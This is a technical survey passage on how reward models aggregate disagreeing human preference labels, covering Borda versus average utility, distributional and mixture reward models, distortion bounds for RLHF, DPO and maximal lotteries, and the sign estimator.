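Developers usually pool the judgments they collect and train the reward model without information about who gave which label. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. This can include the annotator's identity and instructions, facts that only the annotator could see, and random lapses of judgment. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises on college admissions, and most of its users are well off and would rather not read about an aid programme for low-income students. Training on the users' labels makes the chatbot less likely to mention the programme, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the others badly.

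To make such cases visible, they proposed reward models that give each response a distribution of scores. They tested these models on a small population whose utilities they had chosen, so they could calculate the welfare loss.

### When comparisons reveal average utility

Response y has utility u_h(y) in hidden context h and average utility ū(y) over h. If h is the annotator, ū(y) is the welfare of y. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by ū if the residuals u_h(y) − ū(y) are independent and identically distributed across responses. If y has a higher average than z, then y beats any third response at least as often as z does, because their residuals have the same distribution. It also beats z more than half the time, so its Borda score is higher.

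The last step means the majority is also right about every pair. Many simulations give each response a quality that all annotators share and add independent noise for each annotator. With unlimited labels, both Borda and pairwise majority have zero loss in such a simulation, so it can't show which is better.

The condition fails when some responses divide people more than others. Suppose 60% of annotators value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is valued at 3 by 90% of annotators, including everyone who likes A, and at 1 by the rest. Everyone values C at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair the majority prefers the response with the higher average. But the Borda scores are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C, counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore picks B, whose average utility is 3.2 lower than A's. If A's supporters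 valued it at 3.5 instead of 10, every label would stay the same, but A's average would fall to 2.1 and B would be the best choice.

An identity in the same paper shows what Borda does to the utilities:

Borda(y) = E_h[ F_h(u_h(y)) ], whereas ū(y) = E_h[ u_h(y) ].

F_h(x) is the share of responses in the pool that annotator h values below x, with ties counted as half. For annotator h, F_h(u_h(y)) is the probability that y beats a random response from the pool, and averaging this probability over annotators gives the Borda score. Borda thus replaces each utility with its percentile among that annotator's utilities. A gets the top percentile from its supporters whether they value it at 10 or 3.5.

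The two rankings agree if every annotator's utilities are spread evenly over an interval of the same width, because F_h is then a straight line with the same slope for everyone. If utilities are roughly normal, F_h flattens out at both ends, and Borda gives too little weight to strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this harms the low-income students in their example but also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences.

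They then prove that no method that uses only comparisons can order responses by average utility in every population, even with unlimited error-free labels. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everyone, and the other is worth either 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest. The vote splits evenly in both cases, but the second response's average utility is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

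Pooled comparisons also restrict the choice of voting rule. Borda is the only positional rule, up to rescaling of the points, that a developer can compute from the vote shares in each pair. Suppose one annotator ranks B, A, C and another ranks C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if they ranked A, B, C and C, B, A. Under plurality, B and C tie for first place in the first case and A and C tie in the second, so the vote shares don't determine the plurality winner. They don't determine the winner under the best rule for exponential utilities either, so a developer who knew that utilities were exponential would need rankings to apply that rule.

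### Two ways to model a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-variance model assigns each response a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). The probability that an annotator prefers y to z is

P(y ≻ z) = Φ( (μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The categorical model instead assigns each response probabilities p₁(y), …, pₙ(y) of having one of n evenly spaced utilities. Its formula is

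P(y ≻ z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(y) · pⱼ(z) · w(i, j),

where w(i, j) is 1 if i > j, ½ if i = j and 0 otherwise. In the language model experiments, n was 10 and the utilities ran from 0 to 1. Both models learn by maximising the probability of the observed labels. The spread stands for the effect of hidden context and not for a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as labels accumulate.

Φ exceeds ½ only when its argument is positive, so a mean-and-variance model that reproduces the vote shares gives the higher mean to whichever response wins the majority. Choosing the response with the highest mean therefore follows pairwise majority rather than Borda. In the example with A, B and C, the model can match the shares as closely as one likes by giving A a very large mean and a very large spread. It then picks A. This choice loses no utility if A's supporters value it at 10, but it loses 0.7 if they value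 it at 3.5.

In the categorical model, the probability depends only on the order of the n utilities. The researchers assume the even spacing. Any other increasing values would fit the labels equally well and could change which response has the highest mean.

### The synthetic test as a welfare calculation

In the synthetic test, each option is a number a between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 has utility a for everyone. An option at or above 0.8 has utility 2a for half the annotators and 0 for the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda scores, and that the distributional models correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

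They did not calculate welfare, but it follows from the utilities. The average utility of every option is a, because half of 2a is a. The best option is therefore a = 1, with a welfare of 1.

An option a below 0.8 has a Borda score of a + 0.1, because it beats all the lower options, a fraction a of the pool, and half the annotators also prefer it to the top fifth. An option above 0.8 scores a/2 + 0.05, because the annotators who like it prefer it to everything below it, while the others rank it last, tied with the rest of the top fifth. The score approaches 0.9 as a approaches 0.8 from below but is only 0.55 at a = 1, so Borda picks an option just below 0.8 and loses 0.2.

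This happens because moving a from just below 0.8 to 1 raises utility by 1.2 for half the annotators and lowers it by 0.8 for the other half, but in percentiles the first half gains only 20 points and the second half loses 90.

Replacing 2a with c·a, where c is at least 1, changes no labels, because the annotators who like the top options still rank them above all the others and in the same order. The welfare of a = 1 becomes c/2.

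| c | Welfare of a = 1 | Loss from choosing just below 0.8 | Loss from choosing a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

Borda looks perfect at c = 1.2 and poor at c = 3. No rule that uses only these labels can be right for every c. This includes distributional models, which would learn the same distributions whatever c is. If results are averaged over several values of c, a = 1 is the better choice when the mean of those values is above 1.6 and the worse one when it is below.

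The equal split between the two groups also matters, because at exactly half, majority contests between the top options and the rest are ties. If 51% of annotators liked the top options, pairwise majority would pick a = 1, but Borda would do so only if about 82% liked them. Average utility favours a = 1 when the share who like the top options exceeds 0.8/c, which is 40% at c = 2 and 67% at c = 1.2. With c = 2 and 60% in favour, majority therefore picks the option with the highest average utility and Borda does not.

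Errors in the labels would provide some information about c, because annotators err less when they care more. With the error model used earlier and β = 5, about 62% of labels would favour a = 1 over a = 0.9 if c were 2, and 66% if it were 3. But a researcher would need to know β and the size of each group to calculate c from these shares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the impossibility theorem to annotators whose choice probabilities vary continuously with the difference in utility. Halpern and colleagues point out an exception for probabilities that rise linearly with the difference, which is possible only if utilities have a limited range.

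### Independent draws for a single annotator

Both distributional models draw the utilities of the two responses independently, although the same annotator judges both. This can make their predictions wrong when the same people like both responses. In the synthetic test, half the annotators prefer a = 1 to a = 0.9, and the other half value both at 0 and choose at random, so a = 1 gets 75% of the labels. A model with the true distribution of utilities for each response would predict only 62.5%, because it would sometimes compare one annotator's high utility for a = 0.9 with another's utility of 0 for a = 1.

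A false set of distributions fits the labels better than the true set. Suppose the half who dislike the top options valued a = 1 slightly more than a = 0.9, with both still below everything else. Independent draws would then predict exactly 75%, which matches the labels, so more labels would not correct the mistake.

Pairwise labels can't determine how one person's utilities for different responses are related. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this for normally distributed utilities. With three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations predict the same vote shares. In the simplest case, all responses have the same mean utility, and votes on every pair split evenly whatever the correlations are.

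Assuming independence can considerably distort the estimated spread. Suppose two responses have means 0.5 apart, each has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.75. About 76% of annotators prefer the better one. A model that assumes independence and has the right means matches this share only if its standard deviations are 0.5, half the true value. It would then greatly underestimate how badly a response might suit someone.

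### Choosing by the mean or by a low quantile

A developer who has a utility distribution for each response still has to choose a response. The obvious choice is the one with the highest mean, which maximises welfare if the distributions are correct. Siththaranjan and colleagues also consider ranking responses by a low quantile, such as the utility that a response exceeds for 99% of annotators. In their safety experiment, this made the distributional models less likely to prefer unsafe responses to safe ones.

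With the true distributions in the synthetic test, any utility quantile below the median is 0 for the top options and a for the rest. Choosing by such a quantile picks an option just below 0.8, as Borda does, and has the same losses of 0.2 at c = 2 and 0.7 at c = 3. In exchange, it protects people who would get nothing from a = 1.

That protection matters more if those people would be harmed. Suppose they value the top options at −k instead of 0. The labels again stay the same, but the welfare of a = 1 falls to (c − k)/2. If c is 2 and k is 1, a = 1 has a welfare of 0.5, and the low quantile's choice is better by 0.3. A low quantile suits populations in which people dislike options more strongly than others like them, but we can't tell from the labels whether a population is like that.

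It also suits some other criteria, such as Nash welfare. If half the annotators get nothing from any option above 0.8, the Nash welfare of those options is zero. An option just below 0.8 is then best for every value of c, so the missing information does no harm.

A third use is to guard against poor estimates. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* ranked up to 64 candidate responses per prompt by μ(y) + Φ⁻¹(q) · s(y), the q-quantile of a normal distribution. Lower values of q led to better choices, as measured by another reward model that gives each response a single score. This shows that avoiding uncertain responses helped by one common standard, but not that it raised the average utility of people who disagree.

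### Explained variance on real labels

A distributional model can also estimate how much hidden context matters in a dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues use

r² = Var[μ(y)] / (Var[μ(y)] + E[s(y)²]),

the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between responses. The rest is due to hidden context. They applied it to HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one.

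| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both models, r² is lowest for the combined data, where the model isn't given the instruction the annotator followed. This is good evidence that the method can detect a large source of disagreement without labels identifying it. However, the researchers made the disagreement easier to find. The prompts in the original data revealed the instruction, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction. The hidden context was a difference in instructions, which is probably sharper than most differences in taste.

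The level of r² is harder to interpret. A value of 0.53 came from harmlessness labels alone in one model and from the combined labels in the other. Similarly, the true r² in the synthetic test is 0.52 if c is 1 and 0.34 if c is 2, although the labels are identical. A developer can use r² to compare datasets or find prompts to examine more closely, but not to measure how much people's utilities differ.

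### Later distributional models

Some later work tries to determine the scale of the distributions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted vote shares unchanged. This makes the spreads hard to interpret, though it alone would not affect the choice of response, since the ranking by mean or by any quantile stays the same. In practice, the plain model's estimates of mean and spread were also strongly correlated.

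The proposed remedy is to ask whether each response's utility exceeds two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If a share q₁ of the answers are yes for the lower threshold and q₂ for the higher one, then

s(y) = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and μ(y) = τ₁ + s(y) · Φ⁻¹(q₁).

The researchers tested this on simulated annotators with known means and spreads, using 10,000 training examples and averaging results over 20 random seeds. The model with thresholds recovered the means and spreads better than the plain mean-and-variance model, even when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the threshold labels.

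This simulation favours the method because it draws utilities independently from normal distributions, as the model assumes. The utilities in the synthetic test above are not normally distributed. With thresholds at 0.5 and 1, half the annotators value a = 1 above both, whether c is 1.2 or 3. The formula then divides by zero, and the answers still don't reveal c. In the experiments on real datasets, the threshold labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so they contain no direct information about how strongly the human annotators felt.

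*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lets a predicted distribution have several peaks instead of assuming it is normal, so it suits a population split into camps. On HelpSteer2 responses with repeated human ratings, its predictions were closer to the actual rating distributions than a single score per response or one distribution for all responses. It also predicted several peaks more often for responses on which annotators disagreed more. The comparison is with ratings, however, and different people may not use the scale in the same way.

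### Mixtures of annotator types

A mixture model represents annotators as several types, each with its own scores. *MiCRo* (2025), for example, combines several Bradley-Terry models with context-dependent weights. The same type judges both responses in a comparison, which avoids the problem with independent draws. A mixture of the two true groups in the synthetic test would correctly predict that 75% of labels favour a = 1 over a = 0.9.

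Vote shares may not be enough to identify the true groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites earlier proofs that infinitely many mixtures of annotators can produce the same shares. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result, that identifying the types requires rankings of at least three responses. Even a mixture with the right groups could not recover c from error-free labels.

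The choice of pairs can also hide the groups. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) simulated two equally large groups, one that cares only about one quality of a response and one that cares only about another. If the two qualities always rise and fall together in the labelled pairs, the groups give identical labels, and the expected error rate in telling their preferences apart is 50%, the same as guessing. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of how people allocate humanitarian aid, uses recorded facts about respondents to determine which set of preferences applies, so this part of the context is no longer hidden.

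Whether a mixture helps depends on the simulated population. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) tested a method that serves users one after another and learns common preference patterns from the earlier ones. It measured regret, the utility each user loses by not getting their best response. In a simulator with known utilities, the method had lower excess regret than every alternative in all 16 settings where users shared such patterns. Among the last quarter of users in the main experiment, learning from others reduced excess regret by 27% to 31%. In a simulated population without patterns, it raised excess regret by 13% unless the method first checked whether to use what it had learned. These figures are for responses chosen separately for each user, which is easier than choosing one response for everyone.

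*PrefMoE* (2026) similarly found that the advantage of its mixture of reward models over a single model depended on how varied the annotators were. With 10 annotators, whose preferences were fairly alike, the two did about equally well. With 100, the mixture's score hardly changed, while the single model's dropped substantially.

### Tests against a known average utility

Shirali and colleagues come closer to measuring welfare, because they compare trained models with the true average utility of several user types. Their starting point is an approximation of the vote share. Let Δ_h be the difference in utility between two responses for type h, and Δ̄ its average. Then

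E_h[ σ(Δ_h) ] ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ · σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ_h).

Standard training ignores the second term and treats the vote share as if it were σ(Δ̄). The error grows with the variance, which is larger when people disagree more, so a reliable estimate of the variance would bring the model closer to average utility. But Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator of the usual kind, which minimises an average loss over the data, can consistently recover this variance from anonymous labels. The spread that a distributional model learns from such labels therefore depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution. Shirali and colleagues instead estimate the variance from pairs of labels by the same person.

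One simulation tested the correction on a population with three equally common types of people and 40 responses arranged in a circle. The types' favourite responses were ten places apart, and average utility was highest near the two outer favourites. The simulation used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO favoured the middle responses until the correction was applied, when it favoured the outer ones.

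A larger test used a language model and three types of simulated user, who prefer long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on pooled labels ordered 89.6% of test pairs by their true average utility. Shirali and colleagues then sampled labels from all three types until they agreed, and trained only on the agreed labels. This raised the figure to 93.9%. For DPO, the same change raised it from 67.4% to 71.7%.

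The method works because of how the simulated users err. If each follows the Bradley-Terry model and all three agree, the odds that they chose y over z are e raised to the sum of their utility differences. Labels on which they agree therefore reveal the average utility difference. Real annotators whose preferences conflict strongly would seldom agree, and annotators who never err would never agree on a contested pair. The percentages count misordered pairs, so they don't measure welfare loss.

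## Worst-case populations and average results for reward learning

Each test so far measured welfare on a population that a researcher had chosen. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang look instead for the population that is worst for a given method. Each annotator assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), the same error model as in the worked example. In the basic case, each annotator gives one label and the number of annotators is unlimited, so there is no sampling error. A method's distortion is the highest ratio, over all such populations, of the best possible welfare to the welfare the method achieves.

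If training can change the language model without limit, RLHF and DPO both end up always giving the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues compare this with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a method from Munos and colleagues that doesn't fit scores. In NLHF, two copies of the model play a game whose equilibrium is a maximal lottery. Each copy chooses a probability for every response, and the payoff is the expected majority margin between their responses.

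### From win rates to average utility

As noted earlier, win rates can rank responses differently from welfare because σ is not a straight line. It flattens out, so a strong preference moves the win rate by less than its proportional share. A lemma limits the resulting error. Let L = 1/4 be the slope of σ at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β be its average slope between 0 and β. For any two responses,

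β(ℓ·W(y) − L·W(z)) ≤ P(y ≻ z) − 1/2 ≤ β(L·W(y) − ℓ·W(z)).

The proof starts with one annotator, whose utility difference is d = u(y) − u(z). If d is positive, σ lies below its tangent at zero, so σ(βd) − 1/2 is at most βLd. If d is negative, σ lies below the straight line joining its values at −β and 0, so σ(βd) − 1/2 is at most βℓd. Since ℓ is no larger than L and utilities are never negative, neither bound exceeds β(L·u(y) − ℓ·u(z)). Averaging over annotators gives the right-hand inequality, and swapping y and z gives the left-hand one.

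The result for maximal lotteries follows quickly. No response beats a maximal lottery in expected margin, and this includes the best response, y*. The lottery therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with y*, so L·W(lottery) − ℓ·W(y*) cannot be negative, and

W(y*) / W(lottery) ≤ L/ℓ = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5 the limit is about 2.53, so the lottery always achieves at least 39% of the best welfare. Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, at which an annotator has a 1% chance of picking the worst possible response over the best. The limit is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

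### A population in which every contest is a tie

No rule that sees one label per annotator can guarantee a better ratio when there are many responses. Suppose β is 5 and about 2.47% of annotators value only response a, at 1. Everyone else values a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority picks a over a rival 99.3% of the time. The majority picks a 48.75% of the time, because a difference of 0.01 hardly affects their labels. In total, a wins

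0.0247 × 0.993 + 0.9753 × 0.4875 ≈ 0.500

of its comparisons, and all other pairs split evenly too. But a has a welfare of 0.0247 and every other response has 0.00975, so a is about 2.53 times as good.

Each label is equally likely to favor either response, so the data would look the same if another response took the place of response a, and no rule can do better than guessing. With 10 responses, the best welfare is 2.20 times what guessing achieves, and with 100 it is 2.50 times. The shape of σ limits this ratio. A member of the minority has 100 times as much at stake as a member of the majority but moves the win rate only 39.5 times as far from one half, so the ratio approaches 100/39.5, or about 2.53, as the number of responses grows.

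How serious this is depends on the measure. The absolute loss is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, but efficiency is close to zero because the rule does little better than a random choice. Among populations built in this way, the largest absolute loss is 0.21, with a ratio of 2.04. It arises when 41.6% of annotators value only a and the rest value the other responses at 0.35, and all contests are again ties. Judging rules by their largest absolute loss, as in minimax regret, therefore gives a different worst-case population.

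The worst case also requires people to disagree. Let R be the amount by which average utility would rise if everyone received their own favourite instead of the best single response. Brodkey and colleagues prove that a maximal lottery loses at most (L/ℓ − 1)·R, which is 1.53·R at β = 5. If average utility is 0.70 under the best single response and would be 0.75 if everyone received their favourite, the loss is at most 0.077 and the ratio at most 1.12. In the population of ties, R is 0.00975, and the bound equals the actual loss of 0.015. A developer can't determine R from pooled comparison labels, so they would need other evidence that people mostly agree.

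### Borda, Copeland and rules based on first choices

For Borda, Gölz and colleagues have to use the lemma twice. The Borda winner has a higher average win rate than y*, but both averages are against the whole pool of responses, so the welfare of a typical opponent enters the calculation. Each use can loosen the bound by a factor of L/ℓ, which gives an upper limit of (L/ℓ)², or 6.42 at β = 5. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers this to 2L/ℓ, or 5.07, though the older limit is still tighter for β below about 3.8. The table uses whichever limit is lower, along with the highest ratio that Gölz and colleagues' examples produce for Borda.

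| β | Chance of preferring a response worth 1 to one worth 0 | Maximal lottery | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

The examples in which Borda does badly rely on an unbalanced pool of responses. In one example with β = 5, about 2.5% of annotators value b at 1 and a at 0.58. Another 2% value a at 1, and nearly all the rest value only c, at about 0.01. Response c beats b very narrowly and loses to a. If b makes up 99% of the pool, comparisons with b determine the scores and Borda picks c, although a has 3.4 times the welfare of c. Borda would pick a if the three responses came up equally often.

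Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper limit for Copeland's rule, and for large β both rules have a distortion close to β. Worst-case welfare therefore gives a developer little reason to choose between pooled labels and majority labels. Part of the maximal lottery's advantage comes from randomising. When β is large, any rule that selects a single response from pairwise results rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5β/8, compared with β/2 for the lottery.

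Rules based on first choices do much worse. Under plurality, similar responses split the first-place votes, so with m responses the distortion is at least about m/2, up to a ceiling that grows with e^β. Under random dictatorship, which picks a random annotator's favourite response, distortion grows in proportion to m.

The ranking is almost the opposite for annotators who make no errors. In the classical model, where each voter's utilities add up to 1, Borda and Copeland have unbounded distortion, while plurality has the lowest possible distortion among rules that select a single winner. The rankings differ because errors carry information about strength of preference, as in the worked example, which limits the damage that many weak preferences can do.

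By this measure, less reliable labels are better, because σ is almost straight over a short range, so the distortion falls towards 1. But this assumes unlimited labels. If everyone values one response 0.1 more than another, the better one wins 62% of comparisons at β = 5, and about 65 labels are enough for a lead of two standard errors. At β = 0.1 it wins 50.25% of comparisons, and a lead of two standard errors takes about 160,000 labels.

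### Limits on departure from the original model

In practice, developers limit how far training moves a language model by restricting the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the original ones. The fair comparison is therefore with the best policy within that limit. NLHF keeps its guarantee of L/ℓ because that policy is one of the opponents it must not lose to. Gölz and colleagues show that the same holds when training penalises the divergence, as is usual, instead of capping it.

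RLHF can do far worse when nearly all labelled pairs include the same response. Suppose there are three responses, a, b and c, and β = 10. About 0.045% of annotators assign utility 1 to b and 0 to the others. The rest assign 1 to c, 0.1 to a and 0 to b. In direct comparisons, a beats b 73% of the time. If nearly all labelled pairs include c, however, the data mostly show how a and b each do against c. Both almost always lose, but b wins slightly more often, 0.050% of the time compared with 0.035% for a. The reward model fits these common comparisons at the expense of the rare ones between a and b, so it scores b above a.

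This mistake does no harm if the trained model can produce c, which has the highest score and the highest welfare. But suppose the original model splits its output evenly between a and b and almost never writes c. A KL limit of ln 2 is just enough to move all the probability to either a or b. RLHF moves it to b, even though a has 220 times the welfare. In the same construction, the ratio is only 3 at β = 5, but it grows exponentially with β.

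But "practically never" is a strict condition. If the original model wrote c once in a million responses, the same limit would let RLHF raise c's share to about 7%, and the ratio at β = 10 would be about 1.3 instead of 220. The exponential failure therefore occurs only if the labelled responses are almost completely different from the model's own, whereas developers usually collect labels on text that the model or a similar one has written.

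Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the two match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues return to the exponential result and analyse RLHF with rewards clipped to limit how extreme a score can be. They describe RLHF in their title as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

### Which pairs get labels

Gölz and colleagues found that distortion can be unlimited when pairs are not drawn independently. This can happen at any β, even if the model can change freely.

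A chain of eleven responses illustrates how this can happen. In this example, β is 5 and everyone values the first response at 0.5. Each later response is worth nothing to one tenth of the annotators, a different tenth each time, and 0.045 more than the previous response to everyone else. The later response in each adjacent pair wins between 50.1% and 50.8% of the labels, because the tenth who lose a lot cannot outweigh the nine tenths who gain a little. If annotators compare only adjacent responses, the fitted scores rise at every step and the last response gets the highest score. But its welfare is 0.20, and every annotator prefers the first response, since nobody values the last above 0.41. Longer chains with smaller gains can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

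A few labels comparing the first and last responses would expose the problem, but a Bradley-Terry fit weights each pair by its frequency, so rare pairs barely change the scores. NLHF uses each pair's win rate regardless of how often the pair came up, which avoids the problem when labels are unlimited. With finite data, NLHF needs enough labels on the rarest pair, so it replaces a systematic error with a possibly large sampling error.

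The same concern applies to public leaderboards. LM Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes and shows new and highly ranked language models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked language model could therefore be much less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one, though they have not shown that this has happened.

### Average results for random rankings

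One simulation study that bears on how often populations like these would arise comes from the related field of metric distortion, in which voters and options are points in a space and a voter's cost is the distance to the winner. Distortion is then the achieved cost divided by the lowest possible cost. Suppose options x and y are one unit apart and voters split evenly between them. Those who prefer x might be located at x, and the others halfway between the two options. The average cost is then 0.25 for x and 0.75 for y, so choosing y gives a distortion of 3 and tossing a coin gives 2.

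Frank and Lederer (2024), in *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions*, drew rankings from 14 distributions, with 5, 10 or 15 options and between 11 and 201 voters. They generated 1,000 sets of rankings for each combination and applied five randomized rules, including two kinds of maximal lottery. The ordinary kind uses the size of each majority and has a worst-case distortion of 3. The other uses only the winner of each contest, much like a reward model trained on majority labels, and has a worst-case distortion of 4. In the simulations, the two gave almost indistinguishable results. Average distortion for all five rules was mostly between 2 and 2.5.

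Random dictatorship has a worst case of 3, like the ordinary maximal lottery, but it did clearly worse than the other rules when voters and options were points in a three-dimensional cube. It uses only voters' first choices, so it misses options that nearly everyone finds acceptable. Frank and Lederer found a similar pattern in Spotify's daily charts for 2017, with countries as voters and songs as options. A low worst case is therefore a poor guide to how a rule ranks on average, and a higher one may not hurt its average results.

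These averages are still partly worst cases, because only the rankings were random. For each set of rankings, a linear program found the distances consistent with them under which the rule performed worst. This explains why the averages stay near 2 even when all rankings are equally likely. Frank and Lederer prove that in this case every reasonable rule approaches a value between 2 and 2 + 1/(m − 1) as voters are added. In Weber's model, which also makes all rankings equally likely, the welfare ratio approaches 1. The choice of utilities behind the rankings thus matters more here than the choice of rule.

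*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) also searches for the worst utilities behind given rankings. It assumes that annotators make no errors and that each annotator's utilities add up to 1. Under these assumptions, the worst case is always one in which each annotator values their top few options equally and the rest at zero. In the worked example, where 55 annotators rank A, B, C and 45 rank B, C, A, the worst ratio is 3.45 for choosing A and 4.67 for choosing B. A lottery with about 53% on A and 47% on B reduces the worst ratio to 1.6. For rules that choose options at random in proportion to their points, the paper finds that exact worst-case ratios with up to five options are much lower than the general bounds, and that the best rule differs depending on which of the two is used to compare them.

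As another check, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimated individual preferences from people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. The last dataset had 2,387 annotators. Random dictatorship has unlimited distortion in their model too. The bad case occurs when a few people care strongly about something on which nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way, which resembles the population of ties. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this structure in the four datasets, and random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best welfare.

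This matters for RLHF because, in their model, RLHF is equivalent to random dictatorship if labels are free of error and each annotator provides the same share of the labels for every question. The model assumes utilities are linear in fixed features and the trained system picks responses at random, with probabilities based on their scores, so the result doesn't describe a system that always gives the highest-scoring response. The utilities are also inferred from choices, and people who choose more consistently are counted as caring more, so someone who cares deeply but answers carelessly would look almost indifferent. This method could partly explain why the minority with strong preferences is missing.

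### What to make of worst cases and averages

A worst-case bound does not require choosing a distribution of utilities. This is valuable for reward learning because labels often cannot distinguish populations with very different welfare. The bound still depends on the error model and assumes that utilities share a common range from 0 to 1, but these assumptions are weaker than a full utility model.

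The weakness of worst-case analysis is that it judges each rule on its own worst population, which may never occur. Doing better there does not imply doing better on any other population. For example, in model 3 of the worked example with β = 15, the maximal lottery makes the same mistake as majority, while Borda picks the best response despite its worse guarantee.

Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries all choose wrongly whenever between about 1% and 2.5% of annotators like a, so the problem is not limited to the population of ties, where the share is exactly 2.47%. If the minority is smaller than that, a loses every contest, but it remains the best response until the minority falls below about 1%.

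How much this matters on average depends on the assumed distribution of shares. If every share from 0 to 10% is equally likely, the rules fail in about 15% of populations and lose 0.0011 on average. If the share is equally likely to be anywhere from 1% to 3%, they fail in 74% and lose 0.0055 on average. Averages can also be high, as in Caragiannis and Fehrs's result for independent utilities that are almost always zero. A simulation can estimate any of these averages precisely, but a developer who doesn't know how common such minorities are can't tell which one applies.

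## Simulated personas as annotators

To find out how common such minorities are, researchers can base the simulated annotators on real people. They give a language model someone's answers to a long survey and ask it to label responses as that person would. The resulting persona, or digital twin, can label any number of pairs. The utility distribution comes from the language model instead of being chosen by hand, so the results depend on how well the model imitates people.

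Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, used 200 personas to test a new way of fitting reward models.

### A loss that follows the majority

Aouad and colleagues describe each response by a list of features φ(x) and each annotator h by a utility vector v_h, so that u_h(x) = φ(x) · v_h. Annotators prefer y to z with probability σ(u_h(y) − u_h(z)). If the feature differences within pairs are normally distributed, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled labels points in the direction of

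E_h[ w_h · v_h ], where w_h = E[ σ′(v_h · (φ(y) − φ(z))) ].

Average utility would weight everyone equally. But σ′ equals σ(1 − σ), the variance of an annotator's label, so people with strong preferences get the least weight because their labels are the most predictable.

The sign estimator replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with

L(r) = −E[ s · sign(r(y) − r(z)) ],

where s is 1 if the annotator prefers y and −1 if they prefer z. This loss only counts how many labels the scores contradict, so on any single pair it is best to side with the majority of the labels. The sign function is flat except for a jump at zero, which gives gradient descent nothing to work with. Aouad and colleagues therefore approximate it by 2σ(λt) − 1 and gradually raise λ from 1 to at most 15 during training. Apart from constants, this is the Kemeny loss that An and colleagues later proposed, with τ = 1/λ.

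Following the majority gives the right answer if utilities are symmetric around their average. Let e_h(x) be annotator h's utility for x minus the average utility. Symmetry means that for everyone who likes some responses more than average and others less, there is a mirror image with the opposite deviations. If the average utility of y exceeds that of z by t, the share of labels that favour y is

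g(t) = E_h[ σ(t + e_h(y) − e_h(z)) ].

This share increases with t and, by symmetry, is one half at t = 0, so most labels favour the response with the higher average utility. Normally distributed utilities, a standard assumption in economics, meet this condition. A researcher who draws utilities from a normal distribution and collects unlimited labels therefore guarantees that pairwise majority makes no mistakes.

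Ordinary training has no such guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, half the annotators have the utility vector (2, −1) and half have (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0). If the feature differences are independent standard normals, the two groups get weights of about 0.14 and 0.21, and the fitted direction is 13° from the average.

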